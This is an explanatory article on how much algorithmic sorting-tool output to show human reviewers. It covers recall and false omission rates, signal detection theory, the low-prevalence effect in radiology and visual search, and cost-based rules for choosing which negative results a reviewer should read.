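# Information overload in algorithmic decision tools: what to show a human reviewer and what to leave out

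## The problem of the thousand negative results

Algorithmic decision tools sort cases for people. A hospital may use one to find scans that could show a tumour, a law firm to find documents relevant to a lawsuit, and a bank to sort credit applications. In the simplest arrangement, the tool labels each case positive or negative, and a human reviewer then looks at some or all of the results. Meyer (2024), in *Doing AI*, contrasts an algorithm that processes thousands of credit applications an hour with a person who needs several minutes for each. When an organisation shows the reviewer all of that output anyway, the resulting problem is usually called information overload. How much to show is a hard design decision because most of the output is correct and uninteresting, but a small part of it is wrong.

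### One tool, 1,100 cases

Suppose a tool sorts 1,100 cases. It flags 100 as positive and calls the other 1,000 negative. Some of both labels are wrong:

| | Truly positive | Truly negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 55 (false positives) | 100 |
| Called negative | 5 (false negatives) | 995 | 1,000 |
| Total | 50 | 1,050 | 1,100 |

A false positive is a case the tool flagged that is in fact negative. A false negative is a case it called negative that is in fact positive. When a human reviewer calls a negative case positive, the term is "false alarm", which keeps the person's errors apart from the tool's. Four measures follow from the table:

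- Recall is the share of all truly positive cases that the tool flags: 45 of 50, or 90%. Medicine calls it sensitivity.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive: 45 of 100, or 45%.
- The false omission rate is the share of negative results that are wrong: 5 of 1,000, or 0.5%. Lawyers who review documents call it elusion.
- Prevalence is the share of truly positive cases in whatever list someone is reading. It is about 4.5% for all 1,100 cases, 45% for the flagged list and 0.5% for the negative list.

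The same five errors look small or large depending on the denominator. They are 0.5% of the negative results but 10% of the positive cases, so a vendor can truthfully advertise that 99.5% of negative results are correct even though the tool misses one positive case in ten. Overall accuracy is even less helpful. The tool is right about 1,040 of the 1,100 cases, or 94.5%, while a rule that called every case negative would be right about 1,050, or 95.5%, without finding any of the positive cases.

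In real use, nobody can fill in the second row of the table without going back to cases the tool has dismissed. This is the plainest reason to show the reviewer all 1,000 negative results, which include the five cases the tool wrongly dismissed. A reviewer who sees only the flagged list can clear out the 55 false positives, but she cannot raise recall above 90%, however carefully she works. There can also be legal reasons to show the negative results. Meyer points to Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right not to be subject to algorithmic decisions on important aspects of their lives, and to the human oversight that the EU's AI Act prescribes for high-risk systems. He leaves open whether organisations should accept slower processing so that a person views every application. Some people also want the full output shown for the sake of openness.

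However, reading the negative results takes far more time for each positive case found. At three minutes a case, the flagged list takes five hours and contains 45 positive cases, about one for every seven minutes of work. The negative list takes fifty hours. If the reviewer finds all five false negatives, each will have taken ten hours of a fixed review budget, the number of cases or hours that human reviewers can give. She may well miss some, because only five in a thousand cases are positive and people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. She will probably also raise some false alarms among the other 995 cases.

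### Discriminability and criterion

Two reviewers can miss the same number of positive cases for different reasons. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical treatment of such judgements, separates these reasons. It assumes that each case gives the reviewer some amount of evidence that it is positive. The amount varies from case to case along a bell curve and is higher on average for positive cases. The reviewer says "positive" whenever the evidence passes some cut-off.

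Discriminability, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two curves, in standard deviations. It expresses how well the reviewer can tell positive cases from negative ones, whatever her readiness to say "positive". The criterion, written c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the averages. At zero the reviewer leans neither way; the higher the value, the more evidence she demands. If H is the share of positive cases that she calls positive, F the share of negative cases that she calls positive, and z the function that turns a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve, then:

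d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Three imaginary reviewers show the difference.

| Reviewer | Positive cases caught (H) | False alarms (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 |
| Ben | 50% | 2.3% | 2 | 1 |
| Carla | 50% | 16% | 1 | 0.5 |

Ben and Carla both miss half of the positive cases. Ben can tell the cases apart as well as Anna can, but he says "positive" only when he is nearly sure. If he were willing to say it when less sure, he would catch 84% of the positive cases and raise as many false alarms as Anna does. Carla is worse at telling the cases apart. To catch 84%, she would have to call half of the negative cases positive.

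Ben's strictness looks sensible on the negative list, which contains 995 true negatives and five errors. Anna would raise about 160 false alarms to catch about four of the errors, while Ben would raise about 23 and catch two or three. A reviewer who spends days on such a list therefore has a reason to become stricter, like Ben. If she starts to miss more errors, she has not necessarily become worse at telling them from true negatives. An instruction to be less strict might help her, though it would do little for Carla.

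### From Ackoff and Simon to a definition

The worry about surplus output is much older than machine learning. Ackoff (1967), an operations researcher, wrote about the first computerised reporting systems for managers in *Management Misinformation Systems*. He thought managers suffered more from an overabundance of irrelevant information, most of it unrequested, than from the lack of relevant information that the systems' designers assumed was their main problem. He had seen a daily stock report of some six hundred pages circulated to managers. He argued that managers could not be expected to use more information effectively until this "information overload" was reduced, so the main work of an information system was to filter and condense.

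Ackoff supported the case for condensing with a small experiment. Experienced writers cut eight research articles to two thirds and to one third of their length, only by striking out words, and also wrote an abstract of each. Students then took exams that the articles' authors wrote. Those who read the one-third version scored about as well as those who read the full article. Abstracts alone lowered the scores for the four better articles and raised them for the four worse ones. Only two students read each version of each article, and Ackoff called the sample too small for general conclusions.

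Another of Ackoff's stories is closer to the problem of the thousand negative results. A company had installed a computerised stock-control system that reordered parts automatically and printed numerous reports. Ackoff asked for a list of about thirty overstocked items and plotted their stock levels from old daily reports. For more than half of them, the program had confused the maximum stock level with the level at which to reorder. He roughly calculated that the system cost almost $150,000 a month more than the manual one it had replaced. The figures that revealed the error had been in the reports all along. Ackoff blamed managers who felt too incompetent to question the computer, not the volume of paper, so the story is weak evidence about overload itself. It is better evidence that an organisation can print every result without anyone checking it, and that plotting data for a short list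 of items can reveal an error that people missed in the full reports.

Simon (1971), in *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World*, argued that information uses up the attention of those who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", and most of the burden of information falls on its readers. Caulfield (2018), in *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971*, reproduces Simon's example of a Foreign Office whose teletypes fell behind during busy periods in world affairs. The office bought much faster printers, but apparently no one asked whether the officials, including the Foreign Minister, could read the extra dispatches. *Information and Attention* quotes Simon's argument that designers usually start from what a system will supply, when they should ask how much it allows an organisation to withhold from people's attention. By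 that standard, a tool that shows the reviewer all 1,100 results saves her no attention, because she has as many cases to read as before, plus the labels.

Karl Deutsch, a professor of government who replied to Simon at the same event, was less keen on leanness. On Caulfield's reading, Deutsch wanted organisations to keep some redundancy so that relevant information would not disappear at a single bottleneck. His objection holds for a sorting tool if nobody ever checks the results it marks negative, because the five false negatives would then be missed.

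Half a century later, information overload still has no agreed definition. In *Dealing with information overload*, Arnold, Goldschmitt and Rigotti (2023) find that scientific definitions share one element, an inverted U-shaped relation in which more information is associated with better performance up to some amount and worse performance beyond it. One definition they cite refers to information that a receiver can no longer process efficiently without distraction, stress, more errors or other harms. This groups errors with burdens on the receiver. It seems better to separate the two and define information overload as the state in which further information either makes a decision worse or takes more attention than it is worth.

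The evidence for the inverted U is weaker than its popularity suggests. In *Information overload research in accounting*, Hartmann and Weißenberger (2023) trace it to 1960s experiments in which groups received varying amounts of information while planning the invasion of an island in a tactical game. The curve showed how many of the players' decisions built on one another, not whether they were good. Hartmann and Weißenberger note that a higher count need not mean better decisions.

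### Too many cases, too many alerts, too much detail

Researchers use "overload" to describe several situations. Quan and Chin (2026), in *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty*, mention people who must weigh too many alternatives, people who must weigh too many attributes of each alternative, and people whose attention wears down under continuous notifications. The same division applies to sorting tools.

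A list that includes the thousand negative results has too many cases, even if each takes up only a single line on the screen.

Unlike an entry in a list, an alert requires a response, often in the middle of other work. In the example, the tool raises 100 alerts, of which 55 are false positives. A designer who wants to catch the five missed cases can set the tool to flag more cases, but each one moved off the negative list becomes another alert. People who receive many alerts may eventually stop responding properly even to the correct ones, a problem known as alert fatigue.

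Too much detail means showing the reviewer too much information about one case, such as the patient's whole history, forty data fields, or a score with an explanation of the score. Ackoff also described market researchers at an oil company who collected about seventy variables that managers thought relevant to the sales of a new service station, added about half as many again, and built a forecasting equation from the thirty-five or so that proved statistically significant. Another team predicted sales better from traffic flow alone. Ackoff explained that the less people understand a phenomenon, the more variables they need to explain it, so a manager who does not understand what he controls asks for "everything" to be safe.

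Most of the experiments that Hartmann and Weißenberger review gave people more or fewer indicators for a single judgement, often whether a firm would go bankrupt. These experiments test the effect of too much detail about one case, so they apply only by analogy to a list of a thousand cases.

### Wasted time and missed cases

People who object to surplus output often complain both that it wastes the reviewer's time and that it makes her miss what she would otherwise have found. Surplus output can waste her time without causing her to miss more.

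Suppose, using invented figures for the running example, that a reviewer who reads only the flagged list recognises 43 of its 45 positive cases. If she reads all 1,100 cases, still recognises those 43 and also finds two of the five false negatives, her total rises to 45, but she spends fifty more hours. Spending 25 hours per additional case may be worthwhile for an early cancer but is absurd for a misfiled invoice. Suppose instead that the long list tires her or makes her stricter, and she recognises only 38 of the 45 along with two of the five false negatives. Her total is then 40, down from 43 with the flagged list alone, and showing her everything would be a mistake even if the extra hours didn't matter.

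The accounting experiments support the complaint about time more firmly than the one about misses. In most of the studies that Hartmann and Weißenberger compare, people took longer when they had more indicators to consider. Some studies found that accuracy fell as indicators were added, some that it improved, some that it rose and then fell, and some that it did not change. Hartmann and Weißenberger conclude that accuracy probably falls once the load passes a certain threshold, but they rate this link as weaker than the one between load and time. Redundant indicators, which repeat what others already convey, made people slower but more accurate in a 1984 experiment by Belkaoui and less accurate in a 2005 experiment by Rakoto. Hartmann and Weißenberger tentatively attribute the difference to the material added, which was a few more financial ratios in Belkaoui's experiment and whole financial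 statements in Rakoto's.

*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that gave 134 industrial decision-makers either a dashboard or a conversational assistant built on a large language model. The assistant lowered reported mental workload and sped up the less demanding tasks, but neither interface had a consistent advantage in accuracy. Figliè and colleagues also point out that no instrument measures overload directly, so researchers infer it from performance, self-reports, or both. A reviewer's report that she feels swamped is therefore evidence about her effort but poor evidence about how much she misses.

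The complaint about misses is worth taking seriously, especially for long lists. Quan and Chin, drawing on research into how people learn from experience, write that people with overtaxed attention often stop searching early and give rare events too little weight. A false negative among a thousand results is a rare event. To test whether an overtaxed reviewer misses more, an experimenter has to know the right answers in advance, vary how rare the positive cases are, and count false alarms as well as misses.

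## Estimating what a reviewer would find in the full list

Psychologists have run many experiments that meet these conditions, most of them with pictures. An observer looks at hundreds of images and says whether each one contains a target, such as a weapon or a tumour. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for tools among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs on a noisy background. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Researchers have since found this low-prevalence effect in searches for letters, road hazards, weapons in luggage, skin lesions and cancers in mammograms, as Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025) recount in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

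### How rarity leads to misses

Anyone who searches an image has to decide when to call something a target and when to stop looking. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) describe a leading account in which each decision has its own threshold. The threshold for calling something a target is the criterion, c. The quitting threshold sets how long the observer searches before answering "negative".

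Both thresholds shift with experience. In the first two hundred cases of the negative list, the reviewer can expect to encounter only one error. Long searches have almost never turned up an error, so she starts to move on sooner. Nearly everything that looked faintly suspicious has seemed harmless on a second look, so she starts to require stronger signs of an error. She can then miss the next false negative either by moving on before she reaches the detail that reveals it or by looking straight at that detail and dismissing it. Eye-tracking studies have recorded both. According to *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), observers often never look directly at a rare target, and when they do, they reject it more often than they would a common one.

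False alarms typically fall at the same time, as Cox (2026) notes in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*. This is the main reason to describe the change as strictness, because an observer who had become careless would probably make more errors of both kinds.

An early objection was that many of the misses were hasty keypresses. Someone who has pressed "no" a hundred times in a row may press it again before she has taken in what is on the screen. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) reported that observers respond faster when targets are rare, and that many of their misses are hasty answers that they can correct if given the chance. In later experiments with realistic X-ray images of luggage, however, observers still missed more targets when targets were rare, even when they could correct themselves. An undo button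 is worth giving to a reviewer who clicks through a long list, but it probably won't solve the problem of missed rare targets.

### Fifty cancers in a working clinic

People who search for tools or letters in a laboratory have little training and nothing at stake. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested specialists at their real job, reading screening mammograms, where about 0.3% of cases show cancer. Of the 100 mammograms they chose, 50 showed cancers that a biopsy had confirmed, either at the time or after a later screening. The other 50 came from women who had shown no sign of cancer for at least two more years.

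Over nine months, the researchers added these cases to the ordinary work of a large hospital under invented names and record numbers, slowly enough that prevalence rose only to about 1%. Each case went to one of fourteen radiologists who had agreed to take part. None reported recognising a test case in the normal workflow. A radiologist who tried to file a final abnormal report then learned that the case was a test. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the fourteen read all 100 cases, half of which showed cancer, in a single laboratory session of about three hours.

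| | Clinic, about 1% prevalence | Laboratory, 50% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| False alarms | 20% | 27% |

The difference in misses was statistically significant, but the difference in false alarms was not. Radiologists in the clinic missed fifteen cancers. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of these, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so every missed cancer was visible to a specialist.

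The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues explain that they could not vary prevalence within one setting, because radiologists in a real clinic would have noticed at once if the share of cancers rose even to 10%, and a laboratory test at 1% would have needed thousands of normal mammograms. They argue that motivation cannot explain the result, because radiologists should try harder for apparently real patients than for a study. That seems right, but it does not address the consequences of a false alarm. In the laboratory, a false alarm did not send a healthy woman for further tests, so readers may have been more willing to say "positive" there whatever the prevalence. The study cannot separate this explanation from the effect of rarity.

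The percentages also don't quite fit a change in strictness alone. They give a discriminability (d′) of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory, while the criterion (c) falls from about 0.16 to −0.28. If only the criterion had changed, catching 88% of the cancers in the laboratory would have meant a false-alarm rate of about 42%, but the actual rate was 27%. With fifty cancers and fifty normal cases, the difference in d′ could easily be chance. It could also mean that radiologists distinguish cancers from normal cases slightly better in a session set aside for the task than during a working day.

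### Stricter, but not blinder

Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to examine whether rarity makes people stricter about reporting a target or less able to see it. Each comparison was between searches with low target prevalence (1% to 30%) and searches with medium prevalence (40% to 60%). The researchers converted every difference into Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two conditions relative to the spread of scores among participants, so that results from different tasks could be compared.

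For the criterion, the average g was −1.80 (95% confidence interval −2.14 to −1.46). The negative value means that people were stricter when targets were rare. This is a very large effect by the usual standards of psychology, where 0.8 counts as large. For discriminability, the average g was 0.13 (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.37), so the experiments show no reliable change. Caruso and colleagues also estimated the range in which a new experiment's result would probably fall. For the criterion, it was −3.50 to −0.10, all on the side of greater strictness. For discriminability, it was −0.66 to 0.92, so a single study may well find a change in either direction.

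Expertise, time limits and most of the kinds of image the researchers could compare made no reliable difference to the shift, although the researchers had too little data to judge simple shapes. The shift was larger when prevalence dropped further. For each additional percentage point between the two conditions, g grew by about 0.05, so it is about 1.2 larger for a drop from 50% to 2% than for a drop from 50% to 25%.

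The direction of this result is more trustworthy than its size. Small studies reported larger criterion shifts than big ones, a pattern that can arise when journals publish striking results and weak ones go unpublished. Caruso and colleagues think real differences between experiments are the more likely cause, and they doubt that unpublished studies could overturn the finding. They also had to leave out more than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria, because the publications did not report enough data. The average of −1.80 may well overstate the shift, but it would take a lot of missing evidence to bring it to zero.

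#### Feedback after each case

Caruso and colleagues mainly examined whether feedback changes the effect. In many experiments, observers learn after each image whether they were right. The criterion shift was 0.97 larger on the g scale in these experiments than in those without feedback. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that a "no" was correct, so observers are repeatedly shown how rare targets are. Summaries at the end of a block of images made no reliable difference, but all six estimates came from a single publication.

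A reviewer of negative results gets no such messages. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of fake-ID checks by security professionals, explains that nobody would need a human screener if the right answer were already known. Laboratory experiments with constant feedback may therefore exaggerate how strict a real reviewer becomes. But the effect does not depend on feedback alone. The radiologists studied by Evans and colleagues were not routinely told after each case in the clinic whether they were right, and they still missed 30% of the cancers, presumably because they knew from long experience how rare cancer is in screening.

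#### Prevalence below 1%

The negative list has a prevalence of 0.5%, but most experiments in the meta-analysis used between 2% and 5%, and few went below 1%. The straight-line relation between prevalence and strictness doesn't help estimate strictness at 0.5%. It implies almost no further change between 2% and 0.5%, because 0.5% is only 1.5 points further from 50%.

Data from a smartphone game suggest this is too optimistic. Mitroff and Biggs (2013), in *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, analysed millions of searches in Airport Scanner, whose players look for illegal items in luggage. Detection followed a logarithmic curve, on which a fall in an item's frequency from 1% to 0.1% reduces detection about as much as a fall from 10% to 1%. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found 92% of the items that appeared more than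 1% of the time, but only 27% of the thirty items that each appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

These frequencies are for particular kinds of item, not for illegal items as a whole, so 27% is not the detection rate for a list with 0.15% prevalence. They may still matter for the five false negatives. If one is an unusual tumour and another is a common tumour in an unusual place, the reviewer is looking for several things, each rarer than one in two hundred.

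#### Why strictness comes naturally

Taken together, the experiments suggest that a reviewer of the negative list keeps most of her ability to tell an error from a true negative, but demands more evidence before she says anything. She is more like Ben than Carla. In signal detection theory, this is even the right thing to do if she wants to make as few costly mistakes as possible. The best criterion is

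c = (1/d′) × ln[((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)]

where p is the prevalence and ln the natural logarithm. On the negative list, p is 0.005, so there are 199 true negatives for every error. Suppose the reviewer has a d′ of 1.4, like the radiologists in the clinic, and thinks a miss no worse than a false alarm. Her best criterion is then about 3.8, at which she would catch roughly one error in a thousand. She would in effect call everything negative and be right 99.5% of the time.

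The radiologists' criterion in the clinic, 0.16, would be best for this list only if a miss were about 160 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio may be reasonable for cancer. A reviewer of invoices or credit applications has no obvious reason to weigh misses that heavily, unless her employer tells her to and then doesn't complain about the false alarms. Evans and colleagues similarly suggest that caution about very rare events is usually wise in human search but may not be in screening, which is an artificial task. Instructions are one possible remedy, and researchers have also tried seeded cases, for instance in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

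### When rarity makes people less strict

Some experiments have found the opposite. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. The share of dots from the blue half of the range stayed at 50% for half of the students and fell to 6% for the others after the first few hundred dots. As blue dots became rarer, the second group's criterion loosened, and by the end they called some dots blue that they had earlier called not blue.

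The shift still occurred when the researchers warned people that blue dots would become less common, when they asked people to judge consistently, and when they promised $10 each to the five most consistent participants. It occurred after both sudden and gradual drops, and it reversed when blue dots became more common. It also occurred when people judged whether computer-generated faces looked threatening. In the last experiment, participants acted as members of an ethics board and decided whether to allow 240 research proposals. As clearly unethical proposals became rare, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones. Levari and colleagues call this tendency to widen a category as its members become rarer "prevalence-induced concept change".

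Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, traced the conflict with the low-prevalence effect to feedback. The same people judged coloured dots with and without feedback after each answer, while the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10%. They became stricter about calling a dot blue when they got feedback and less strict when they didn't. Their ability to tell the colours apart (d′) stayed much the same in both conditions.

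Lyu and colleagues' explanation depends on what an observer can keep track of. Without feedback, she knows only her own answers, so after a long run of "no" she may suspect that she is overlooking things and start to say "yes" more often. With feedback, she also knows her errors. When targets are rare, more of those errors are false alarms, so she tries to reduce them by saying "yes" less often. A second experiment, with shapes from bumpy to rounded, gave similar results, except that people who had just finished the part with feedback stayed strict after the feedback stopped and did not widen the category.

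Concept change looks weaker in tasks closer to real review work. *How one block of trials influences the next* (Wolfe, 2022) describes a large online experiment with skin lesions. Volunteers without feedback became only slightly less strict when disease was rare, and the change was not statistically reliable. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025), novices and medical professionals were asked to pick out blast cells, abnormal white blood cells that are often a sign of leukaemia. When the share of blast cells fell from 50% to 20%, both groups became stricter if they received feedback, though the professionals changed less. Neither group changed much without feedback.

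From these and earlier experiments, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe conclude that concept change is robust when people get no feedback, do not know how common positive cases are, and have no clear standard to judge by. If people know that positive cases are rare, the low-prevalence effect can occur without feedback.

Most reviewers of a negative list know that errors are rare. They can see from the tool's label that each case is probably negative, and a vendor who advertises that 99.5% of negative results are correct has told them the prevalence. The low-prevalence effect is therefore more likely. Concept change seems more plausible when nobody has told the reviewer how good the tool is and the category is vague, as with documents "relevant" to a lawsuit or payments that look "suspicious". She might then catch more of the five errors, but she would also raise more false alarms. She would also judge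 the last cases on the list by a looser standard than the first, which would matter if the organisation had to treat them all alike.

### Attention over a long list

A reviewer may also miss errors because her mind is on something else. Dewis and colleagues think this explains much of the low-prevalence effect. They recruited people online to search for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays, and analysed the results of 60 participants. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for some participants and in half for others. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked participants whether they had just been thinking about the search or about something else. They gave participants no feedback on their answers.

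People whose minds had wandered were less accurate, whether or not a T was present. On the displays that contained a T, people in the rare-target group also reported more mind wandering. When Dewis and colleagues compared statistical models of the misses, the best one included mind wandering and left out prevalence. They do not claim that mind wandering is the whole explanation, because some of the other models fitted almost equally well and the claim would be hard to reconcile with two decades of other research.

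Their caution seems justified. Participants reported on their own thoughts after answering, and someone who suspects she has just missed a T may be more willing to admit she was daydreaming. The result is also in some tension with the meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues. Mind wandering made both kinds of error more common, so if it were the main cause, d′ should drop when targets become rare, but the meta-analysis found no reliable drop. Both sets of results are consistent with mind wandering making a modest contribution. That would matter in practice, because advising reviewers to be less strict doesn't help when they aren't paying attention.

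None of this is direct evidence of fatigue. Dewis and colleagues compared rare targets with common ones, not the start of a session with its end, and their participants saw simple letters, not scans or contracts. We can reasonably expect a reviewer to read the nine-hundredth negative result less carefully than the ninth, but we can't use these findings to calculate how much her detection rate falls with each hour of work.

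### The cost of reading all 1,000 results

We can use the radiologists' results in the clinic to make a rough estimate for the running example. It is only illustrative, because it applies rates from mammography to a list that could contain anything. Suppose the reviewer finds 70% of the errors, raises false alarms on 20% of the true negatives, and spends two minutes on each case instead of three.

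- Time: 1,000 cases × 2 minutes = 2,000 minutes, or about 33 hours.
- Errors found: 5 × 70% = 3.5 on average.
- False alarms: 995 × 20% = 199.
- Time per error found: 33.3 hours ÷ 3.5 = about 9.5 hours.

If she also recognised all 45 positive cases on the flagged list, the share of positive cases found would rise from 90% to 97%. In cancer screening, that gain might be worth a week of a specialist's time. But if each of the five errors had an independent 70% chance of being found, she would find all five only about one time in six, so an organisation could not claim to have found every error just because it had read every negative result.

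The 33 hours also exclude the time needed to follow up on the cases the reviewer flags. She raises about 57 false alarms for every error she finds, and someone has to check each flagged case to tell which it is. At ten minutes per case, the follow-up would take another 34 hours and bring the total to about 19 hours per error found. In medicine, follow-up can also mean a biopsy or weeks of worry for the patient.

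Other assumptions give different totals:

| Reviewer | Errors caught | False alarms | Errors found | Hours per error, reading only | Hours per error, with follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the clinic | 70% | 199 (20%) | 3.5 | 9.5 | 19 |
| As in the laboratory | 88% | 269 (27%) | 4.4 | 7.6 | 18 |
| Stricter, with the same d′ as in the clinic | 50% | 86 (8.6%) | 2.5 | 13 | 19 |
| As in the clinic, but with errors that are harder to see | 40% | 199 (20%) | 2 | 17 | 33 |

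With follow-up included, the stricter reviewer takes about as much work per error found as the reviewer in the first row, because she finds fewer errors but also creates less work for others. Errors that are harder to find raise the work per error more, because the reviewer finds fewer of them while reading just as much and raising just as many false alarms.

The last row may be closer to the truth than the first. Evans and colleagues used cancers that radiologists had either found at screening or could see in hindsight, so all fifty were visible to a trained eye. A tool missed the five cases on the negative list, and the features that made them hard to recognise, such as a faint outline or an unusual form, may make them hard for a person to recognise too.

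Vision research supports this worry. *Errors in visual search* reports that people miss clearly visible targets more or less at random, so a second look has a fair chance of finding them. When a target is hard to see, they are more likely to miss the same one again. In *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, people searched the same displays twice. They missed a target both times in 17.8% of cases when the display included a harder target, and in 4.8% when it did not. The difference came mostly from missing the same target twice. These experiments compare two searches by the same person, not a person with an algorithm, but they show that some misses depend more on the case than on chance.

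Other differences also suggest that the reviewer would miss more cases. The negative list has half the prevalence of the clinic in Evans and colleagues' study. Few organisations can staff a review with specialists, and *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained observers can miss 40% or more of targets at a prevalence of 10% or below. The word "negative" beside each case may also sway the reviewer.

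But 70% could be too low if the tool makes mistakes that people would not. Ackoff needed only a plot of about thirty items to see that a stock-control program had confused two quantities. Anyone who opened the file might easily notice that the software had read a scan upside down or never loaded the second page of a contract, and a careful reviewer could then find nearly all five.

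## Choosing which cases a person should see

Reading all 1,000 negative results takes about 19 hours of work for each error found, including follow-up. That figure is an average over all the negatives, from those that scored just below the level at which the tool flags a case to those that scored far below it. A designer can use these scores to decide which negatives the reviewer should read.

### A rule for each case

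A case is worth sending to a reviewer when the expected benefit of reading it exceeds the expected cost:

p × h × B > c + (1 − p) × f × a

- p is the chance that the case is positive.
- h is the chance that the reviewer catches it if it is positive.
- B is the benefit of a catch.
- c is the cost of reading the case (and has nothing to do with the criterion, which shares the letter).
- f is the chance that the reviewer raises a false alarm if the case is negative.
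- a is the cost of a false alarm.

The reviewer spends time reading every case, but a false alarm occurs only when a case is negative and she calls it positive. The rule therefore multiplies a, the penalty for a false alarm, by the probability that both happen.

Both sides of the inequality can be measured in minutes of work. The earlier mammography estimates are h = 70%, f = 20%, c = 2 minutes and a = 10 minutes. For a random case from the negative list, p is 0.5%, so the left-hand side is 0.0035 × B and the right-hand side is about 4 minutes. Reading the case is worthwhile only if B, the value of a catch, is more than about 1,140 minutes, the same 19 hours as before.

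Solving the rule for p gives the lowest probability at which a case deserves a look:

p > (c + f × a) / (h × B + f × a)

If the organisation values a catch at ten hours of work, a case is worth reviewing when its probability of being positive is at least 4/422, or just under 1%. A randomly chosen negative result falls below that minimum, but a case that is 98% likely to be negative is above it, because it has a 2% chance of being positive. When misses are serious, a designer who sends reviewers only the cases with a probability near 50% will leave out many they should read.

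The inputs are often rough. Many tools produce scores that rank cases sensibly but are not true probabilities, so the designer has to check that about one in a hundred cases scored at 1% is positive. If errors are harder to see and h is 40% instead of 70%, the minimum rises to about 1.7%, so the organisation should read fewer cases.

### The hundred highest-scoring negatives

Suppose the 100 highest-scoring negatives in the running example contain four of the five false negatives. The reviewer could read only those 100, all 1,000, or 100 chosen at random.

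| Cases read | Errors among them | Reading time | Errors found | Hours per error, reading only | Hours per error, with follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 highest-scoring | 4 | 3.3 hours | 2.8 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Other 900 | 1 | 30 hours | 0.7 | 43 | 86 |
| All 1,000 | 5 | 33 hours | 3.5 | 9.5 | 19 |
| 100 at random | 0.5 on average | 3.3 hours | 0.35 | 9.5 | 19 |

If catching an error is worth ten hours of the reviewer's time, the 100 top-ranked cases are well worth reading and the other 900 are not. The choice is even clearer if the reviewer has only 3.3 hours, enough to read 100 cases. Spreading that time over the whole list would leave 12 seconds a case, and reading 100 cases picked at random would find an eighth as many errors as reading the top 100.

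Nearly all of the shortlist's benefit comes from the time it saves. The reviewer spends 30 fewer hours reading, but finds 2.8 errors instead of the 3.5 she would find by reading everything. The table assumes that she catches 70% of the errors in the cases she reads with either list. The shortlist does not make her better at spotting errors. One in 25 of its cases is an error, compared with one in 200 on the full list, but 4% is still low enough for the low-prevalence effect to apply.

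The example tool's overall accuracy is realistic. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* (Alhasan, Azzam and colleagues, 2025) pooled studies of commercial tools that look for bleeding in brain scans. On average, the tools flagged 89.9% of the scans with a bleed and correctly cleared 95.1% of those without one. The corresponding figures for the example tool are 90% and 94.8%.

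It is less certain that four in five missed cases would be in the top tenth of the negatives. *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening* reports a test in which an AI system scored 2,652 mammography exams, 653 of them with cancer, from 1 to 10. Leaving out exams scored 5 or less would have cut reading by about 47% and missed 7% of the cancers. Leaving out only those scored 1 or 2 would have cut reading by 17% and missed 1%. Among the exams scored 5 or less, those scored 3 to 5 therefore included about six in seven of the cancers, but also made up nearly two thirds of the exams. This is much weaker sorting than the example assumes, though newer tools may do better. If the top hundred held only two of the five errors, a reviewer reading them would still catch 1.4 on average, four times as many as in a random hundred.

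### Thresholds, middle bands and rankings

The simplest way to choose cases is with one score threshold. Cases above it go to a person, and the rest count as negative without review. Lowering the threshold has the same effect as adding the highest-scoring negatives to the reviewer's list.

With a single threshold, people still read every flagged case, including those that are almost certainly positive. A second threshold can remove these too, leaving the reviewer only a middle band of uncertain cases. The idea goes back at least to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 analysed when a pattern-recognition system should decline to decide. His rule is to decline whenever the probability of the most likely answer falls below a certain level, which depends on how much worse an error is than declining.

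Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested a middle band on fact-checking. They used the language model GPT-4o, without internet access, to estimate the probability that statements drawn from Wikipedia were true, and adjusted the estimates to match the actual share of true statements. About 1,500 people then judged 30 statements each, with access to the model's estimate and web search.

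Let x be a model's estimate of the probability that a statement is true. Following the model gives an accuracy of x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. Agarwal and colleagues compared this with people's accuracy at each value of x. People did worse than the model when x was below 0.33 or above 0.69, and better between those values. At x = 0.5, where following the model is no better than tossing a coin, people got 62% right.

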